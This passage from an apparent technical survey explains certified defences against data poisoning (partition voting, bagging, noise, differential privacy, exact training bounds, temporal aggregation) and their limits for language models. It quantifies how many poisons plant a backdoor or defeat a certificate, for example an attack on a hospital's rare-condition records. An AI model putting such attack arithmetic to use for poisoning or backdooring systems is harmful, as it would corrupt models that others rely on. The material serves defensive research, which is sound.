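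The planted behaviours were also easy to learn, since gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command each require the model to connect a trigger with one kind of output. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisons. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant a command that adapts to its surroundings, or subtle flaws in the code that a model writes. The higher thresholds for agents suggest that complexity raises the number of poisons needed, though no experiment has varied complexity alone.

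Forgetting is another reason not to assume that 250 poisons would be enough for the largest models. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 250 evenly spread poisons lie about a billion tokens apart. In a corpus a hundred times larger, the gap would be about a hundred billion tokens, and the model would have far more time to forget what it learned from one poison before training on the next.

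## Certified defences

Certified defences limit how much each training example can affect a prediction, then work out how many examples an attacker would have to change to alter that prediction. Unlike filters, they don't try to find the poisoned examples.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate for one prediction proves that an input x would get the same label if the model had trained on any dataset that differs from its training set D by at most r added or removed examples. Replacing an example or changing its label counts as one removal and one addition.

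An empirical test covers only the attacks that someone has tried. A bound on average error, such as the one Steinhardt and colleagues derived for a fixed filter, covers every attack of a given size but doesn't identify which inputs are safe. It also assumes that the test data resemble the clean training data, which a certificate for one prediction doesn't need to assume.

The owner can compute a certificate from training data that may already contain poisons. The proof covers every dataset that differs from the training set by at most r examples. If the clean set is among them, training on it would have produced the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the certificate rules out only mistakes caused by poisoning within that limit.

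Researchers usually report the certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate for at least r changes. This measure is calculated as if the attacker could make a different set of r changes for each input. If r changes can flip either of two correct predictions but not both, the certified accuracy on those two inputs is zero, although the attacker cannot push the real accuracy below 50 percent.

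### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first certificates of this kind for attackers who can add or remove arbitrary examples. The method assigns each training example to one of k partitions with a hash function, a fixed rule that uses only the content of that example. Like the voting learner of Hanneke and colleagues, it then trains a separate model on each partition and returns the most common predicted label.

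For images, the partition rule adds up the pixel values, divides by k and takes the remainder. If the partition depended on an example's position in the file, one inserted example would shift all the later ones and could change every model. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

Adding or removing an example then changes one partition, one model and at most one vote. The most damaging change moves a vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by 2, so r changes narrow it by at most 2r.

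Suppose 250 models cast 160, 60 and 30 votes for three labels. Even if an attacker changes 49 votes, the first label still wins by at least 111 to 109. Changing a 50th vote can produce a tie at 110. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered label, so a tie changes the prediction only if the runner-up has the lower number. The third label would need 65 changed votes to tie with the first. If the attacker replaces training examples instead of adding them, each replacement can affect two partitions, so the certificate covers only 24 replacements.

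The proof assumes that every poison does the most harm possible, so the guarantee holds even for poisons that look like normal data. It also holds against an attacker who has seen the whole dataset, knows the hash function and has designed the poisons to beat this defence.

### The vote as a median

With two labels, 0 and 1, the majority vote is the median of the k models' outputs. A poison, however extreme, can change only one output, so it moves a label's share of the vote by at most 1/k. Its influence on the prediction is bounded, as a single point's influence on a median is. The vote also has the median's breakdown point of 1/2, so the certificate can never exceed k/2 changes.

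A covariance filter applies a robust estimator to the gradients, which limits the error in the parameters, but an attacker can still worsen the prediction on a chosen input within that limit. Taking the median of the predictions avoids this problem because the bound applies to the prediction itself.

The disadvantage of partitioning is that one poison can corrupt a whole model. With 50,000 examples and 250 models, 49 poisons are about 0.1 percent of the data but can control 19.6 percent of the votes. Partitioning can multiply the contamination fraction by the number of examples per model, which is 200 here. More partitions reduce this factor but leave each model with less training data.

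### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which certified accuracy is 50 percent.

| Dataset | Training examples | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated on half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
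| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a vote among models trained on only 20 images each can withstand hundreds of poisons. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reaches over 90 percent accuracy, and voting lowers that by more than 20 percentage points. Half the test images are then guaranteed safe against nine changes to the training data, or 0.018 percent of it. The gradient-matching attack described earlier used 500 poisons on the same dataset. The guarantee for half the images stops at nine changes, but that doesn't mean ten poisons would succeed.

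The best number of models depends on the size of the attack the owner wants to defend against. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 19.4 percent at 20 changes and must be zero above 25. With 250 models, it is 34.0 percent at 20 changes and 13.6 percent at 50.

Training the 3,000 MNIST models takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, though the owner can train them in parallel. After training, every prediction still requires running all the models.

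The certificates are much larger when the attacker can change only labels. The images can then be trusted, so all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset, and each needs labels only for its own partition. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions on half the test images were certified against changes to as many as 392 training labels.

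### Using each example more than once

The partition proof assumes the worst case, in which every poison moves a vote from the leading label to the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi improve on this in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) by letting each example reach several models. They split the data into kd small partitions and train kd models, each on d partitions. Each model still gets 1/k of the data on average, and each example still reaches 1/k of the models.

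Each poison now affects a fixed group of d models, so the attacker cannot choose the models individually. Suppose k is 250, d is 16, and the votes divide in the same proportions as before, giving 2,560, 960 and 480. A typical group of 16 has about ten models that vote for the leading label, four for the runner-up and two for the third. A poison that switches the whole group to the runner-up takes ten votes from the leading label and adds 12 to the runner-up, so the gap narrows by 22 instead of 32. If every group were typical, the attacker would need 73 poisons instead of 50. Real groups vary, and the attacker would start with the groups that have the most votes for the leading label, so the actual increase is smaller.

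With d = 32, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten changes to the training set rose from 46.4 to 50.3 percent, and accuracy on clean data stayed the same. This required training 1,600 models instead of 50. On the traffic-sign dataset, the largest gain was 4.8 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much it matters to assume a separate budget for each input. With 50 models on CIFAR-10 and an attack limited to one change, certified accuracy was 67.9 percent with a separate budget for each input and 68.8 percent when the same change had to be used for all inputs. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger attacks, where the difference may be greater.

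### Bagging

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed partition. These samples are so small that most contain no poison. If an attacker replaces 50 of 50,000 images and each model trains on 200 random draws, a model's sample contains no poison with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or 81.9 percent. The attacker can therefore lower the leading label's expected vote share by at most 18.1 points and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The attack cannot change the prediction if the leader is more than 36.3 points ahead.

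Vote shares of 64 and 24 percent satisfy this condition, but the owner can only estimate the shares by training a finite number of models. With 1,000 models and an allowed error of 0.1 percent, the owner can prove a lead of only about 31 points, not 40, which is too small to satisfy the condition. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, and over millions of predictions some probably will be wrong.

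Wang and colleagues compare published results on CIFAR-10. At ten poisons, partitioning certifies more than 46 percent of test images and random sampling fewer than 40 percent. At 20 poisons the figures are about 34 percent and under 25 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair to random sampling, because some of its certificates cover a broader class of attacks.

### Adding noise

Bagging assumes that one poison in a sample ruins the model. If the attacker can make only small changes to each image, the owner can also add random noise to mask them. Researchers first developed this method, called randomized smoothing, to defend against altered test inputs. An early version for poisoning added noise to the whole training set, so the noise had to mask the changes to all the poisoned images at once.

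Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine the two ideas. Sampling and adding noise turn a dataset into a probability distribution over possible training sets. If the distributions from the clean and poisoned datasets are close, the vote shares they produce must be close too. The f-divergences are a family of measures of the distance between two distributions, including total variation. Rose and Oprea calculate a limit on this distance from the type of noise, the sampling method and the attacker's budget, so a new combination doesn't need a new proof.

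In the bagging example, suppose the attacker can move each replaced image by at most twice the standard deviation of the noise. A sample with s poisons can then shift the vote by at most 2Φ(√s) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x. This limit is 68 percent for one poison and 84 percent for two. Averaging over the number of poisons in a random sample gives a maximum shift of 12.7 points instead of 18.1, so the leader needs to be only 25.3 points ahead. However, noise makes the images harder to learn, which tends to shrink the lead.

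When the attacker could make small changes to both the training images and the test image, the older method certified nothing useful on the digits 1 and 7 once more than 0.5 percent of the data was poisoned. The combined method kept over 45 percent certified accuracy at 2 percent poisoning. The benefit depends on the changes being small, and on MNIST, doubling the permitted change removed nearly all the advantage over plain bagging. Adding noise to the labels helped only in two-class problems. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment.

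### Certificates from differential privacy

In the simplest form of differential privacy, replacing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome of a randomized algorithm by at most e^a, where smaller values of a mean stronger privacy. Replacing r records multiplies that probability by at most e^(ra).

The same limit protects against poisoning. Suppose a private training algorithm produces a model that gives x the leading label with probability 0.64 and the runner-up with probability 0.24. After r replacements, the first probability is at least 0.64e^(−ra) and the second at most 0.24e^(ra). The order cannot change as long as

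r < ln(0.64/0.24) / (2a) = 0.49/a

The guarantee covers no replacements when a = 1, four when a = 0.1, and 49 when a = 0.01. Stronger privacy requires more noise in training, which greatly reduced accuracy in Geiping and colleagues' experiments. The probabilities describe many possible training runs, so any one trained model may still give the wrong answer.

According to Rose and Oprea, Ma and colleagues (2019) used this property to bound a model's overall accuracy, and Liu and colleagues (2023) extended it to single predictions.

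### Bounds on the training run

All these methods change how the owner trains the model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies a single model trained by ordinary gradient descent. At each step, it updates a region that contains every set of parameters training could reach under any allowed poisoning. If every set of parameters in the final region gives x the same label, the prediction is certified.

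The simplest way to track the region is to keep a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, but this can greatly overestimate the attacker's power. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, each step moves it a tenth of the way towards the average of the data, and poisons can shift the result of each step within a range of 0.001. The real range of θ never exceeds 0.01, because each step shrinks the earlier differences by a tenth. A method that treats θ and its gradient as independent widens the range by a tenth at each step instead, and gives a range of about 138 after 100 steps. The certificate is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe prediction, but it is incomplete because it fails to certify many safe ones. Sosnin and colleagues obtain tighter limits with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers.

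Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, eliminate the overestimate. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and an exact certificate. If the solver runs out of time, its current bound is still sound.

The experiments used linear models and between 80 and 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only when fewer than six labels were changed. In every experiment, the existing looser methods certified no predictions, which the researchers attribute to the datasets' small size. Both approaches also assume fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of the data, so a certificate applies to one particular training run.

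### The lethal dose conjecture

The certified numbers are small, and a better proof might increase them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that no defence could exceed. Suppose even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input's label reliably. The conjecture is that, with N training examples, any defence can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisons for that input. It assumes that the attacker knows the clean distribution and can both add and remove examples.

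For example, if a learner needs 200 examples and has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 250 poisons. With that many, a random set of 200 examples contains one poison on average. Partitioning comes close to the limit, since 250 models trained on 200 examples each can tolerate up to 125 changes. If the conjecture is true, no method can improve on partitioning by more than a constant factor, provided the partitions use the most efficient learner.

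Wang and colleagues prove the same scaling in three simplified problems:

- *Known groups, unknown names.* The learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k classes and only has to find out which label belongs to which class. This takes on the order of k examples. The attacker can swap the labels of two classes by changing on the order of 1/k of the data, and the result looks exactly like honest data with the two names exchanged.
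- *Pure memorization.* There are m unrelated inputs, and the label of one gives no information about the others. The learner needs on the order of m examples to meet the right one, and the attacker needs to change on the order of 1/m of the data.
- *Normal distributions.* Each class is a normal distribution around an unknown centre. The closer an input lies to the midpoint between two centres, the more clean examples the learner needs and the fewer poisons the attacker needs.

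The first problem helps to explain why label-only attacks are much easier to resist. When Levine and Feizi learned features for the digits 1 and 7 from unlabelled images, the labels added little further information. Their method then certified every correctly classified image, 95.5 percent of the total, against changes to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels.

The conjecture seems too pessimistic when honest labels are noisy. If the correct label for some input appears 51 percent of the time and the wrong one 49 percent, a learner needs about 1,140 examples to identify the more common label with 75 percent confidence. With a million examples, the conjectured limit is then on the order of 900 poisons. But the correct label leads by about 20,000 across all the examples, so a learner that takes the majority of all the labels can withstand nearly 10,000 changed labels. A vote among 880 models with 1,140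 examples each would tolerate only about 200. The gap between the majority learner's tolerance and the conjectured limit widens as the labels get closer to an even split, so a constant factor cannot account for it.

Suya and colleagues object that the conjecture can exaggerate the threat from indiscriminate attacks. The conjecture concerns one input at a time, but different inputs may need different poisons, so one set of poisons may not harm many of them.

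The practical suggestion is to look for learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained the same networks on automatically altered copies of the images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. The networks then reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on the traffic signs. This allowed more partitions, which doubled the number of tolerated poisons on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

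### Rare groups

If a rare group's label cannot be inferred from other data, a learner has to see at least one member of the group. For a group that makes up a share p of the data, this takes on the order of 1/p examples. The conjecture then limits the number of poisons that can be tolerated to the order of pN, the size of the group. This fits the hospital example, where 1,010 false records overrode 1,000 genuine ones.

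Partitioning makes the attack on the hospital easier, although it is the only one of the two methods with a proof for each patient. If the hospital divides its 100,000 records among 250 models, each model trains on about four of the 1,000 patients with the rare condition. The certificate can cover at most 124 or 125 changes, because it is calculated as if one poison could change a model's vote. The attacker actually has to outnumber the genuine records of the condition in half the models. An attacker who chose the models with the fewest such records could do this with roughly 430 poisons, less than half the number needed against a single model that follows the majority in the full dataset.

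If there are only 100 such patients, two thirds of the 250 models train without any of them. With 50 models, each would train on about two of these patients, but the certificate could never exceed 25 changes for any input.

### Attacks bounded in time

A limit on the number of poisoned examples gives little protection if the attacker can easily add more, for example by posting more pages or opening more accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead limit the attack's timing. They assume that each training example is marked with the date it became available and that attackers cannot forge these dates. The *earliness* of an attack is how long before the end of data collection it started, and its *duration* is the time from its first poison to its last.

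Temporal aggregation trains a new model in each period on data from the last n periods, then takes a vote among the latest k models. An attack that started within the last t periods can affect only the last t models. An attack that lasted t periods can affect at most t + n − 1 models, because each period's data is used to train n models. These limits hold however many examples the attacker adds or removes in that time.

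Consider an owner who trains a model every month on three months of data, and whose latest 25 models vote 18 to 7. If an attack affects five of these models, the vote is still at least 13 to 12, so the prediction is safe from any attack that started within the last five months, and from any earlier attack that lasted no more than three months. The actual theorem can give longer limits, because some of the affected models may already have voted for the runner-up.

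Wang and Feizi built a test from 191,939 news headlines, published over 71 months in 41 categories. Each model had to classify a month's headlines using only earlier ones. Most categories were active in only some of the months, which is a problem for a method that discards old data. An attack that lasts long enough to affect more than half of the voting models can also exceed what any certificate covers. The proof relies on recorded dates, so an attacker who can alter an old page without changing its recorded date could reach models that the proof treats as safe.

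### Triggers and shared components

A vote certificate compares two models on the same input. If that input contains a trigger, the certificate proves that poisoned training didn't change the answer to it. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, this protects against backdoors as long as the trigger doesn't work on models trained on clean data. A small mark in the corner of a photograph probably meets this condition, but a sticker that covers most of a traffic sign may not. Certified accuracy on ordinary test images also doesn't show how many images would keep their certificates with a trigger added. Rose and Oprea's framework covers the test-time change directly, but only if the change is small.

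The proof also requires that each poisoned example affect only the model or models it is assigned to. If all the models start from the same pretrained network, poisons in the pretraining data can affect every vote. The large certificates against changed labels depend on sharing a pretrained network, which is safe in that setting only because the attacker cannot alter the images.

### Certificates for language models

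The certified results above concern digits, photographs, traffic signs and small tables of data, and the test of temporal robustness used short headlines. Language models could in principle choose each next word by the same vote. If the vote withstands r changes at every word, so does the whole answer, so the answer's certificate is only as large as that of its closest vote.

The main obstacle is that each model would get too little data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents planted a backdoor. Certifying an answer against that many documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes, so the owner would need at least 501 models even if they all agreed. Splitting a corpus of 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 520 million tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter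 model the owner could train on the whole corpus. The owner would also have to run all 501 models to generate each word.
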